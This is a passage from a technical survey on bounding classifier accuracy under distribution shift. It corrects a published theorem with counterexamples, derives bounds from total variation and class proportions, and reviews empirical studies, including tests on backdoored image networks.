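Here $U$ is the upper bound on overlap from means and balls, but any other proven upper bound would work. The last step is valid only if $q \le p$, a condition missing from their theorem. If $q > p$, accuracy falls as overlap rises, so replacing $\eta$ with the larger $U$ gives a number that is too low to be an upper bound. For a backdoored network tested on images with the trigger, $q$ is about 0, so the bound is about $pU$. With $p = 0.98$ and $U = 0.6$, that is about 0.588.

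### The assumption about the shared part

Replacing $s$ with $p$ assumes that the classifier has the same accuracy on the shared part as on the whole source. The theorem does not list this assumption, but the first line of the proof relies on it by multiplying the shared density by $p$ at every input. Because $p$ is an average over the whole source, accuracy on the shared part can be higher or lower than $p$.

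A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, target inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, and the classifier is right exactly on the inputs between 0.5 and 1. Then $p = 0.5$, $q = 0$ and $\eta = 0.5$, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.25, but the true target accuracy is 0.5. Accuracy did not change because the shift replaced the half of the source on which the classifier was always wrong with another half on which it is also always wrong.

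When $q = 0$, the true accuracy can be as high as the smaller of $p$ and $\eta$, while the formula gives their product. The difference is never more than 0.25, which the example reaches. The relative difference can be larger than in the example. If $p$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1, the formula gives 0.01 and the true accuracy can be 0.1.

How accurate a model is on the shared part is something one can measure. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the change in a model's average loss into three terms. With error as the loss, these are:

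1. the error on the shared part with source labels, minus the source error;
2. the error on the shared part with target labels, minus the error there with source labels;
3. the target error, minus the error on the shared part with target labels.

They consider several definitions of the shared part. One, which is also used here, is proportional to the smaller of the two densities. The one they mainly use is proportional to the product of the densities divided by their sum. They report that their qualitative conclusions depend little on the choice.

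In these terms, Fu and colleagues assume that the changes in items 1 and 2 add up to zero. In the counterexample, the three terms are −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Cai and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that predicts whether a person is employed. Trained on data from West Virginia, it is right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower in Maryland because it has more of the people for whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, because people with the same demographics have different chances of having a job in the two states, or because Maryland has people of a kind that is rare or absent in West Virginia. Only the last explanation fits the theorem, which attributes the entire loss of accuracy to the shifted part.

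Under covariate shift, nobody needs target labels to estimate $s$. With $r$ for the ratio of target to source density and $c$ for the function that is 1 on correct answers,

$$\eta\,s = \mathbb{E}_D[\min(1, r)\,c].$$

One can estimate the first term of the target accuracy by reweighting the labeled source examples, counting an example less if it is rarer in the target than in the source. For day and night the weights are 0.625 and 1, and the average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.595, which equals 0.7 × 0.85. Cai and colleagues get their weights from a domain classifier. Because such weights are learned, the result is an estimate of the first term, not a proven limit on it.

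### When the theorem holds anyway

In one common situation the assumption is unnecessary. Suppose the target is a mixture of an exact copy of the source, labels included, and some other distribution $N$:

$$D^* = \sigma D + (1-\sigma)N.$$

If $q$ is now the accuracy on $N$, the target accuracy is exactly $\sigma p + (1-\sigma)q = q + (p-q)\sigma$. The target density is at least $\sigma f_D$ everywhere, so the overlap is at least $\sigma$, and $U$ is also at least $\sigma$. If $q \le p$, the target accuracy is therefore at most $q + (p-q)U$, which is the formula of Fu and colleagues.

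Their backdoor illustration is of this type. A proportion $\sigma$ of the test images are clean and the rest carry the trigger, and the network misclassifies nearly all of the triggered images. With 70% clean images and $p = 0.98$, the accuracy is 0.686, and no valid $U$ can be below 0.7. Mixing also weakens the evidence of a shift, because the difference between the source and target means is only $(1-\sigma)$ times the difference between the means of clean and triggered images. The gap in any test function shrinks by the same factor.

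The shift from 80% to 50% day images also has this form, because the new test set is 0.625 of the training distribution plus 0.375 of night images. With $q = 0.60$ and $U = 0.7$, the formula gives 0.796, and the true accuracy is 0.775. If the two mixtures are swapped, the classifier trains on the even split and the test set has 80% day images. The source accuracy is then 0.775, and the shifted part consists of day images, with $q = 0.95$. The formula gives 0.8275, but the true accuracy is 0.88. Here the test set does contain a copy of the source distribution, and the bound fails because $q$ exceeds $p$.

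In the uniform example, the target does not contain a copy of the source, because half of the source has disappeared. Whether a copy is present is often clear from how the data arose. The target contains one when an attacker adds images to a stream and leaves the clean ones unchanged, but not when the data come from a hospital that treats a different population.

### A bound without the assumption

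A weaker bound holds under covariate shift with no condition on the shared part. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the classifier is right at input $x$. The shared part contributes

$$\eta\,s = \int \min(f_D, f_{D^*})\,a(x)\,dx.$$

The smaller density is at most $f_D$, so this is at most $p$. And $a(x)$ is at most 1, so it is also at most $\eta$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{D^*} \le \min(p, \eta) + (1-\eta)\,q.$$

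The auditor knows only that $\eta$ is at most $U$, so the bound has to cover every overlap from 0 to $U$. While $\eta$ is below $p$, more overlap replaces inputs of accuracy $q$ with inputs of accuracy up to 1, and the right-hand side rises. Beyond $p$ the source has no more correct answers to contribute, and the right-hand side falls. The maximum is at $\eta = p$, or at $\eta = U$ if $U$ is smaller. So

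$$\mathrm{Acc}_{D^*} \le q + (1-q)\min(p, U).$$

In the uniform example this gives 0.5, the true accuracy. No tighter bound is possible from $p$, $q$ and $U$ alone, because the classifier's accuracy reaches this one when the overlap equals $\min(p, U)$ and the classifier is right on the whole shared part.

Dropping the assumption costs little when the source accuracy is high. The difference between the two formulas never exceeds $(1-p)U$. For $U = 0.7$ and $q = 0.2$:

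| Source accuracy p | Formula of Fu and colleagues | Bound without the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
| 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.760 |
| 0.80 | 0.620 | 0.760 |
| 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.680 |

The bound without the assumption stays the same as long as $p$ is at least $U$, because the classifier may have made all its mistakes on inputs that the target has dropped. For the street images, the bound is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.88, which equals the source accuracy. To prove that night images lower the accuracy to 0.796 or less, the auditor must know that the target still contains a copy of the source.

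### Where q comes from

Both formulas increase with $q$, so an upper limit on $q$ is enough. Without one, $q$ may be 1, and the bound without the assumption becomes 1. The formula of Fu and colleagues gives a lower value at $q = 1$, namely $1 - (1-p)U$, or 0.93 for $p = 0.9$ and $U = 0.7$. This value is not an upper bound, however, because $q$ is larger than $p$.

A distance alone, however large, cannot show that accuracy has fallen, and a better proof would not change this. The classifier that rescales brightness keeps its accuracy even with zero overlap, and $p$ and $U$ do not rule out a classifier that is right on every target input.

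The theorem's result depends more on $q$ as the distance grows. When the overlap is zero, the whole target is the shifted part, so the target accuracy is $q$ and the theorem returns the number that the auditor put in. This happened with the forest plots above 3,000 meters, where TabPFN's accuracy of 0.069 is also its $q$.

Source data can help only in part. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the source distribution does not determine any label probabilities in a region where it has no probability. If the shifted part lies entirely in such a region, a source sample of any size is compatible with both $q = 0$ and $q = 1$. They make the point about guarantees, where the same gap leaves one term of an earlier bound undefined, but it applies equally to upper bounds. The source does contain some night images, however,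 and under covariate shift their labels are enough to estimate $q$.

An upper limit on $q$ for unfamiliar inputs has to come from knowledge of the shift. If a backdoor makes the classifier output the attacker's chosen label on 97% of the images whose true label is different, accuracy on those images is at most 0.03. A digit classifier tested on letters has $q = 0$ because it cannot output a letter. Without such knowledge, someone has to label target examples, and could then use those labels to measure the target accuracy directly.

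### When labels change too

Without covariate shift, $q$ can mean two different things. One can still split the target by inputs alone and let $q$ be the accuracy on the shifted inputs, judged by their target labels. The classifier may then be right on all of the shared inputs whatever its source accuracy was, so $p$ drops out:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{D^*} \le q + (1-q)\,U.$$

If $U$ is at most $p$, this is the same bound as before, so the assumption of covariate shift only matters when $U$ exceeds $p$. Without it, the bound can then fail. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 95% of the source and both labels flip while the inputs keep their distribution, its accuracy rises to 0.95, but $U$ is 1 and $\min(p, U)$ is 0.05.

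One can also split the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The bound $q + (1-q)\min(p,U)$ then holds for every kind of shift, and a $U$ computed from unlabeled inputs remains valid. But $q$ becomes harder to determine, because the shifted part now includes familiar inputs with new labels, which comparing inputs cannot locate. If the bank's new definition of default relabels 4% of its records, a model that gives all of these records their old label has $q = 0$, and its accuracy falls by 4 percentage points.

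### Class proportions in place of q

Even if we don't know the classifier's accuracy on the shifted part, we may know how common each class is in the target. For example, a disease registry may show that 10% of a hospital's patients have a condition. If a model flags 27% of the hospital's patients, at least 17% of its answers must be wrong, so its accuracy is at most 83%.

To prove this for any number of classes, let $Y$ be the true label, $\hat Y$ the predicted label and $E$ any set of classes. Then

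$$P(Y \in E) - P(\hat Y \in E) \le P(Y \in E,\ \hat Y \notin E) \le P(\hat Y \ne Y).$$

For the $E$ with the largest gap, the left-hand side equals the TV between the true and predicted class frequencies, so the error is at least this TV. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the two-class case by comparing the averages of $Y$ and $\hat Y$. The bound uses no training data, no $q$ and no distance between source and target inputs.

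A distance comes in when the aim is to limit every classifier that uses certain features, before anyone has run it on the target. Write $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ for the class proportions in source and target, $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\pi^*$ for the predicted ones, and $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_{D^*}$ for the two errors. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi^*) \le \mathrm{TV}(\pi, \hat\pi) + \mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi, \hat\pi^*) + \mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi^*, \pi^*).$$

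The outer terms on the right are at most $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_{D^*}$. The middle term is at most the TV between the source and target distributions of the features $Z$, because the classifier computes its predictions from $Z$ and processing never increases TV. Rearranging gives

$$\varepsilon_D + \varepsilon_{D^*} \ge \mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi^*) - \mathrm{TV}(Z_D, Z_{D^*}).$$

Zhao and Gordon state this for two groups of people instead of a source and a target, but the proof is the same.

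Suppose positives fall from 50% in the source to 10% in the target, while the features have the same distribution in both. A classifier's source and target errors sum to at least 0.4. A classifier with no source error flags half of the target inputs as positive, so its target accuracy is at most 0.6. With a source error of 0.05, the limit is 0.65. But a classifier that flags 10% of inputs in both places can have a source error of 0.4 and no target error. The inequality therefore gives an upper bound on target accuracy only if the source error is known.

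Some methods for adapting a classifier to new data try to give the source and target identical feature distributions. In domain-adversarial training, a network learns features from which a domain classifier cannot tell source from target, while also learning to label the source correctly. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, give the example of a source with equal numbers of cats and dogs and a target with 25% dogs. If the feature distributions match perfectly and the source error is zero, the target accuracy is at most 75%. They propose to require only that the target density of the features never exceed a fixed multiple of the source density. If positives fall from 50% of the source to 10% of the target, a multiple of 1.8 allows a classifier to make no errors on either.

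Here, in contrast to the case of $q$, a larger TV between the features weakens the bound. The bound therefore needs an upper limit on that TV, but a test function can only prove a lower limit. We could use $\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi, \hat\pi^*)$ instead, since predicted class frequencies are easy to measure. But if the target predictions and target proportions are both available, comparing them directly always gives a limit on target accuracy at least as strong as the longer inequality.

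Zhao and Gordon's experiment gives a sense of how much error such bounds leave out. They trained networks to predict high income from 1994 US census records, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. An adversarial term in training, with varying weight, pushed the features for men and women to look alike. The lower bound below is the difference of 0.197 between the two groups minus the gap in predicted high incomes:

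| Adversarial weight | Gap in predicted high incomes | Lower bound on summed errors | Measured summed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.007 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 |

The errors rose as the predictions became more alike. The bound does not imply this rise, since even its largest value, 0.169, is below the error of 0.275 measured without the adversarial term. At the heaviest weight, the bound is less than half the measured error, because it counts only mistakes that change class totals and these networks also made many others.

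### The Jensen–Shannon version

The better-known form of this result uses a different distance. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, work with the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$. It is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure from information theory, from each distribution to the midpoint of the two. With $d_{\mathrm{JS}} = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}$, they prove for two classes that

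$$\varepsilon_D + \varepsilon_{D^*} \ge \tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\pi, \pi^*) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_D, Z_{D^*})\big)^2,$$

provided that the class proportions are at least as far apart as the features. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend it to any number of classes.

The value depends on the base of the logarithm. Zhao and colleagues note that the divergence lies between 0 and 1, which means base 2, since with natural logarithms the maximum is 0.693. For proportions of 50% and 10%, the midpoint is 30%, and with $H$ for the entropy in bits,

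$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = H(0.3) - \tfrac12\big(H(0.5) + H(0.1)\big) = 0.881 - 0.734 = 0.147.$$

With identical features, the source and target errors sum to at least 0.073. Natural logarithms would give 0.051. The TV form gives 0.4 for the same shift. The first bound is weaker partly because the last step of its proof replaces $(\sqrt{\varepsilon_D} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{D^*}})^2$ with the larger $2(\varepsilon_D + \varepsilon_{D^*})$. If the source error is known to be zero, skipping that step gives a target error of at least 0.147.

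Zhao and Gordon show that the TV form is always the strongest when the features have the same distribution in source and target. When the distributions differ, the Jensen–Shannon form can be stronger. Suppose positives rise from 0% of the source to 10% of the target, and the classifier sees a single yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for 45% of source inputs and 55% of target inputs. The TV distance is 0.1 for both the labels and the feature, so the TV form gives a bound of 0. The Jensen–Shannon form gives 0.010, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is larger for a change near 0% than for the same change near 50%. Both bounds are valid, so one can compute both and keep the larger.

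Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose within 10 iterations, then gradually declined while source accuracy kept improving. This pattern is expected if matching the features forces errors on the target. The collections also differ in how the digits look, so this experiment alone doesn't show that class proportions caused the decline. However, Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern on datasets whose classes they had artificially unbalanced.

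### Where the class proportions come from

Tachet des Combes and colleagues show when the target proportions can be estimated from unlabeled data. If the features have the same distribution within each class in source and target, and the classifier's table of true against predicted labels on the source is an invertible matrix, the predicted label frequencies on the target determine the true class proportions.

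Suppose the hospital's model flags 90% of patients with the condition and 20% of those without it, in both source and target. If a share $\pi^*$ of target patients has the condition, the model flags a fraction $0.2 + 0.7\pi^*$ of all target patients, so a flag rate of 27% means that $\pi^*$ is 10%. This share and the two rates then give the exact accuracy, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81, so the upper bound of 0.83 is unnecessary.

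The estimate also fails when the feature bound is strongest. If the features have identical distributions, the model flags the same share of inputs in source and target, so the calculation returns the source proportions. If 50% of the source and 10% of the target were positive, it would give 50% for the target. For an upper bound on accuracy, the target proportions must come from other data, such as a registry, a survey or a labeled sample.

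Even with the correct class proportions, a bound can miss all of the error. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are positive. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are positive. A rule that marks everything between −1/2 and 3/2 as positive is always right. The features add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input, so both become uniform between 0 and 1. Each feature value then has opposite labels in source and target, so the source and target errors of any classifier using these features sum to exactly 1. But half of the inputs are positive in both source and target, so the TV and Jensen–Shannon forms both give a lower bound of 0 on that sum.

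## How close does the upper bound come to the true accuracy, and when is it empty?

Fu and colleagues tested their accuracy bound on backdoored networks, using MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), YouTube Face (faces from videos) and a subset of ImageNet (photos). For each dataset they mixed clean images with altered ones that the network almost always misclassifies, and raised the clean share $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They set $q$ to 0 and computed the bound with the $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute coordinates), the $L_2$ norm (the Euclidean norm) and the $L_\infty$ norm (the largest absolute coordinate). They applied each norm to the raw pixels, a hidden layer of the network and the network's output.

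The measured accuracy stayed below every bound. For the digits and the faces, where the alteration is easy to see, the bound from raw pixels with the $L_\infty$ norm was the tightest. For the traffic signs and the photos, where the alteration is hard to see, raw pixels gave the loosest bounds and the hidden layer the tightest. Fu and colleagues published these results only as plots, but a short calculation shows how large the gap between the bound and the accuracy must be.

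### The gap in a mixture

The test distribution is again the mixture $D^* = \sigma D + (1-\sigma)N$, where $N$ now stands for the altered images, and with $q = 0$ the true accuracy is $\sigma p$. Let $L$ be the lower bound on the TV between $D$ and $N$ that the chosen norm and space give. Since mixing shrinks every difference in averages by the factor $1-\sigma$, the proven TV between $D$ and $D^*$ is $(1-\sigma)L$ and the accuracy bound is $p\,(1 - (1-\sigma)L)$. Subtracting the true accuracy gives

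$$\text{gap} = p\,(1-\sigma)(1-L).$$

If clean and altered images do not overlap, the TV between them is 1, and $1 - L$ is the part of it that the means and balls missed. For $p = 0.99$:

| Clean share σ | True accuracy | Bound with L = 0.3 | Bound with L = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.960 | 0.893 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.842 | 0.505 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.020 |

With half the images altered, the same theorem can thus be off by 35 percentage points or by one.

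The true accuracy and the bound are both linear in $\sigma$, and both equal $p$ at $\sigma = 1$. Fu and colleagues note that the two coincide when the shift vanishes. They must, because without altered images the test distribution is the source distribution. Even a bound with $L = 0$, which reflects no difference between the distributions, is exact there.

The experiment is also a weak test of the theorem, because $L$ cannot exceed 1 and so the gap cannot be negative when $q$ is exactly 0. Only sampling error, a wrong value for $r_B$ or a positive $q$ could have put a measured accuracy above a bound. If the network still gets 2% of the altered images right, a bound that assumes $q = 0$ fails once $L$ exceeds about 0.98, so the tightest bounds are the most sensitive to a small error in $q$.

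Fu and colleagues suggest reading a large difference between the true accuracy and the bound as a sign of a large shift. The difference grows with the share of altered images when $L$ is fixed, but for a fixed share it shrinks as the shift becomes easier to detect. Computing the difference also requires the true accuracy, which makes the bound unnecessary.

### A small change in every pixel

Suppose images have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every pixel is on average 0.1 brighter in the target images than in the source images. The means then differ by $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ in the Euclidean norm. The largest possible norm is $r_B = \sqrt{784} = 28$, so the mean term is $2.8/(2 \times 28) = 0.05$ and the overlap is at most $U = 0.95$. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel value halves $r_B$ and lowers $U$ to 0.90.

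Average brightness alone gives a far better bound. Suppose average brightness is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.02 in both distributions. The two means are then five standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them misclassifies 0.6% of the images on each side, so the overlap is at most 0.012. The formula that uses only means and variances, applied to average brightness, gives a bound of 0.14.

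The mean term is so weak because it compares the shift with the largest norm an image could have, and this norm grows with the number of pixels. Real images vary much less than that in average brightness. The shift is obvious because the many small changes all go in the same direction, but the formula does not account for their shared direction.

This can determine whether the accuracy bound becomes sharp or does not improve at all. Suppose brightening leaves the correct labels unchanged and the classifier has $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$. The target contains no copy of the source, so the safe formula is $q + (1-q)\min(p, U)$. It gives 0.95 whether $U$ is 0.90, 0.95 or 1, so measuring the distance between the means does not tighten the bound. With $U = 0.012$ the bound is 0.506, and the true accuracy lies between 0.494 and 0.506. In general, a limit $U$ on the overlap improves this bound only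 if it is below the source accuracy $p$, so less evidence of a shift is needed when $p$ is higher.

The choice of norm matters when the change is concentrated in a few pixels. The next table compares the uniform brightening with a shift that turns 16 pixels from always black to always white. It lists the upper bound on overlap from the mean term alone, centred on mid-gray:

| Norm | All 784 pixels brighter by 0.1 | 16 pixels turn from black to white |
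|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| $L_2$ | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.90 | 0 |

The $L_\infty$ norm depends only on the pixel whose average value changed most, and here that pixel separates the two distributions completely. This may be why $L_\infty$ on raw pixels gave the tightest bound for the digits and the faces.

### A kernel that is too narrow

A very narrow kernel can miss almost the whole difference between two distributions. Let the source be uniform on 50 points and the target uniform on 50 other points, all so far apart that the kernel is practically 0 between any two of them. The TV is 1. The average similarity within each distribution is only 1/50, the chance of drawing the same point twice, and the similarity between the distributions is 0. Hence

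$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}} = 0.2.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt 2$ gives a TV of at least 0.14, so the overlap is at most 0.86, although the true overlap is 0. With $m$ points on each side, the lower bound on TV is $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.014 for 5,000 points.

Marking the inputs where the witness function is positive recovers the full TV if both distributions are known. With only samples, this works only at points already sampled. A sample of 50 source inputs contains 64% of the source points on average, so marking those points proves a TV of about 0.64 on new data. If inputs never repeat, as with photographs, a kernel this narrow detects no difference that holds on new images. A wider kernel helps if the source points are closer to each other than to the target points.

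### Features that hide the shift

Features computed from the inputs can reduce the TV to zero. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) compared the layers of CodeBERT, a language model for program code. They scored each test function by its distance to the nearest training function and used the AUROC to measure how well the score separated familiar code from three kinds of unfamiliar code. The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar function has a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

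Before the first layer, the AUROC was exactly 0.5 because the features came from a summary token at the start of the input, and that token's representation is the same for every input at that stage. A distance measured only there would have shown no shift. The average AUROC was 0.711 after one layer, peaked at 0.739 in layer 3, and was 0.708 in the last layer.

An AUROC also implies a lower bound on TV. For any cutoff, the share of unfamiliar inputs above it can exceed the share of familiar inputs above it by at most the TV. This limits the area under the curve that plots one share against the other, and an AUROC of $A \ge 0.5$ therefore requires

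$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1-A)}.$$

For code from unseen projects, the AUROC in layer 3 was 0.776, which corresponds to a TV of at least 0.33, or an overlap of at most 0.67. The classifier's accuracy on that code was 0.517, barely above guessing. The overlap estimate is far from enough to explain this low accuracy by itself, and it is a sample estimate without a margin for error.

A shift can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy without changing the distribution of its outputs. Suppose a classifier labels equal numbers of cats and dogs with accuracy 0.99, and a shift makes it swap the two labels without changing its confidence. Its accuracy drops to 0.01, but half of its answers are still "cat" and half "dog". The output distributions are identical, so $U$ is 1 and the upper bound stays at 0.99.

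In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the hidden layer gave tighter bounds than raw pixels for the traffic signs and the photos. They infer that the clean and altered images are harder to tell apart as raw pixels. This is true for human eyes and for comparisons based on means and balls, but the TV between the two distributions is at least as large in pixel space as in any layer computed from the pixels. The hidden layer represents the difference in a form that a comparison of means can detect. However, hidden features usually have no range known in advance, and an $r_B$ that is too small would also make a bound look tighter.

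### Does accuracy fall as distance grows?

Better test functions can fix all three kinds of looseness, but they cannot provide $q$. A practical alternative is to fit the relation between accuracy and distance on past shifts and apply it to a new one. This gives an estimate rather than a bound, because the new shift may not follow the same relation.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested this idea on 12 networks trained on ImageNet. They altered test images digitally, for example by blurring them, and fitted a linear regression from the distance between original and altered images to the drop in accuracy. They computed most distances from the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. Then they applied the regression to images that differed because of how they were collected, such as newly gathered photos, video frames,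 artistic renditions and sketches.

Assuming no change in accuracy gave an average error of 23 percentage points. The regression on MMD reduced this to 10 points, so the distance did help predict accuracy. But using the network's average confidence (the average probability it gives to its chosen label) directly as the accuracy estimate gave an error of only 9.2 points. The best method had an error of 5 points and replaced the distance with the difference in average confidence between the two sets of images. Distances from a domain classifier were not significantly better than assuming no change.

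The fitted relation failed when the kind of shift changed. On artificial alterations held back from the fit, the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the features, had an error of 3.9 points, as good as the difference in confidence. On the natural shifts, it did worse than average confidence. The hardest case was ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Even the difference in confidence was off by 39 points there, and the regressions on distances were worse than average confidence, at 48.

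A saturated distance may explain the weakness of the domain classifiers. Once a classifier separates source from target perfectly, the distance is at its maximum, whether the shift is harmless or greatly reduces accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that guarantees built on such distances are then vacuous, even if accuracy has not dropped.

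### Tests from 2026

Newer tests on other kinds of data have not produced a dependable rule linking distance to performance. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied a model that looks for tumors in microscope images. They used three hospitals with the same scanner as the reference and two hospitals with other scanners as the new data. At both new hospitals, MMD and the Wasserstein distance were about 25 times as large as the normal variation within the reference data, but the AUROC for telling tumor from normal tissue fell by about 0.25 at one and rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the other.

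A third measure, the Mahalanobis distance, even ranked the hospitals in the wrong order. This distance scales differences by the variation in the reference data. It was about 130 times its normal value at the hospital where performance collapsed and 270 times at the hospital where performance improved. Guan and Zhou tested 20 batches of 5,000 images from each hospital. All batches from a hospital share its scanner and staining, so the tests cover only two shifts, which is enough to refute a general rule but not to show how often it fails.

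*Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of programs that detect AI-written text, took detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on text from other language models. The loss in AUROC tended to be smaller for models whose text was farther from ChatGPT's. The Spearman correlation between distance and loss, which compares the two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order, was −0.369. One detector's AUROC fell by 0.085 and 0.080 on the two nearest models and by 0.009 on a more distant one. The p-value was 0.07 and the baselines came from samples of 200 texts, so this is weak evidence that distance helps a detector, but it clearly doesn't support the usual expectation that the loss grows with distance.

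The code study of Ievtushenko and colleagues shows how the answer can depend on what one compares. Their classifier has to tell a C or C++ function with a security flaw from its repaired version. When they sorted all test functions into ten equal groups by distance from the training data, accuracy was 0.834 in the nearest group and 0.479 in the farthest. Sorting the functions by type of shift gave a different picture:

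| Test functions | Average distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From projects absent in training | about 0.65 | 0.517 |
| With flaws disclosed in a later year | 0.705 | 0.574 |

The later flaws were farther from the training data than the functions from unseen projects, yet the classifier did better on them. The functions from unseen projects had moved in a more harmful direction, because their repaired versions lay closer to the center of the flawed training examples than to the center of the repaired ones. Distance also predicted individual mistakes poorly, ranking wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.593.

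For regression, *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) examined networks that imitate climate simulations. Error tended to grow more when the shift was larger, as measured by the energy distance (another distance between whole distributions). The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.57, depending on the region, season and physical process. Squaring them shows that distance accounts for 4% to 32% of the variation in error growth.

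The strongest positive result comes from Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *TabMF*, who trained two networks to turn a whole labeled table into one list of numbers. On nine tasks with natural shifts, the distance between the source and target tables had Spearman correlations of 0.933 and 0.917 with the average loss of accuracy across several kinds of classifier. Other ways of summarizing a table gave correlations from 0.850 down to −0.150, so the result depends heavily on how the table is summarized. Nine tasks are few, and Kamel and colleagues do not claim that the best methods differ reliably from each other. More importantly, their networks use the target labels as well as the inputs, and anyone who has those labels can measure the classifier's accuracy directly.

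### Watching the classifier instead of the inputs

The difference in confidence did better than the distances in the ImageNet tests, perhaps because it depends on how the classifier responds to a shift. Later work has mostly used the classifier's outputs too. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between distance and accuracy as often inconsistent and compares 12 measures computed from a classifier's outputs. The most reliable combined the confidence of individual predictions with the spread of all predictions across the classes. Measuring the spread catches a classifier that confidently gives nearly every input the same label.

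Some of these measures are distances. One is the optimal transport distance between the predicted probabilities and a reference distribution over the classes, which is large when predictions are uncertain or when some classes are predicted too often. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tested a variant of it on 18 datasets. The variant's accuracy estimates were off by 6.72 percentage points on average, close to the best method's 6.53. A distance can therefore help estimate accuracy if it measures a change in the classifier's predictions, though it would still fail in the example of exchanged labels.

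Nguyen and colleagues monitor TabPFN by briefly retraining its last stage to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying right on some labeled source examples. On familiar data these aims conflict, so the error measure on the labeled examples stays high, and an unusually low value triggers an alarm. This signal tracked how much harm a shift did more closely than how large the shift was. With $K$ calibration runs and a chosen level $\alpha$, a batch from the source distribution triggers a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$. But their proof that the method detects shifts covers only very severe ones, and the condition it requires did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it.

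Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Ievtushenko and colleagues also trained a larger language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to find flawed code. From the nearest to the farthest group of functions, its accuracy fell from 0.680 to 0.539, but its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78, which would have predicted a loss of 3 percentage points instead of 14. Rosenfeld and Garg found the same tendency across many image datasets and training methods. Three methods that estimate accuracy without labels were accurate on average, but their estimates were usually too high, and the overestimates were larger when the true accuracy was lower.

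## Can the same distances guarantee a minimum accuracy?

The TV inequality guarantees a target accuracy of at least $a - t$, where $a$ is the source accuracy, but only if the TV is known to be at most $t$. Establishing that bound requires further assumptions, because samples alone can prove only that two distributions are far apart.

### Why samples cannot prove closeness

Suppose inputs come from a trillion possible points. If source and target are both uniform over all of them, the TV is 0. Suppose instead that the points are split at random into two halves, with the source uniform on one half and the target uniform on the other. The TV is now 1. An auditor draws 10,000 inputs from each distribution. With or without the split, the chance that any point turns up twice is about 0.0002. If none does, the auditor sees 20,000 different random points in either case and cannot tell from them whether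 there was a split.

Suppose the auditor's method reports an upper limit on TV and is wrong at most 5% of the time. After a split, it must report 1 at least 95% of the time. Since the samples look the same with or without a split, it must also report 1 about 95% of the time when the distributions are identical.

*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) states that, without structural assumptions on the distributions, any upper confidence limit on TV has to be trivial. Lower limits can be informative because the difference between the two distributions' probabilities of any single event is a lower bound on TV, and both probabilities are easy to estimate. Lower limits can stay informative even if TV shrinks as the samples grow. Michel and Näf judge their lower bounds by how fast TV can shrink while the bound still recovers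 a fixed fraction of it.

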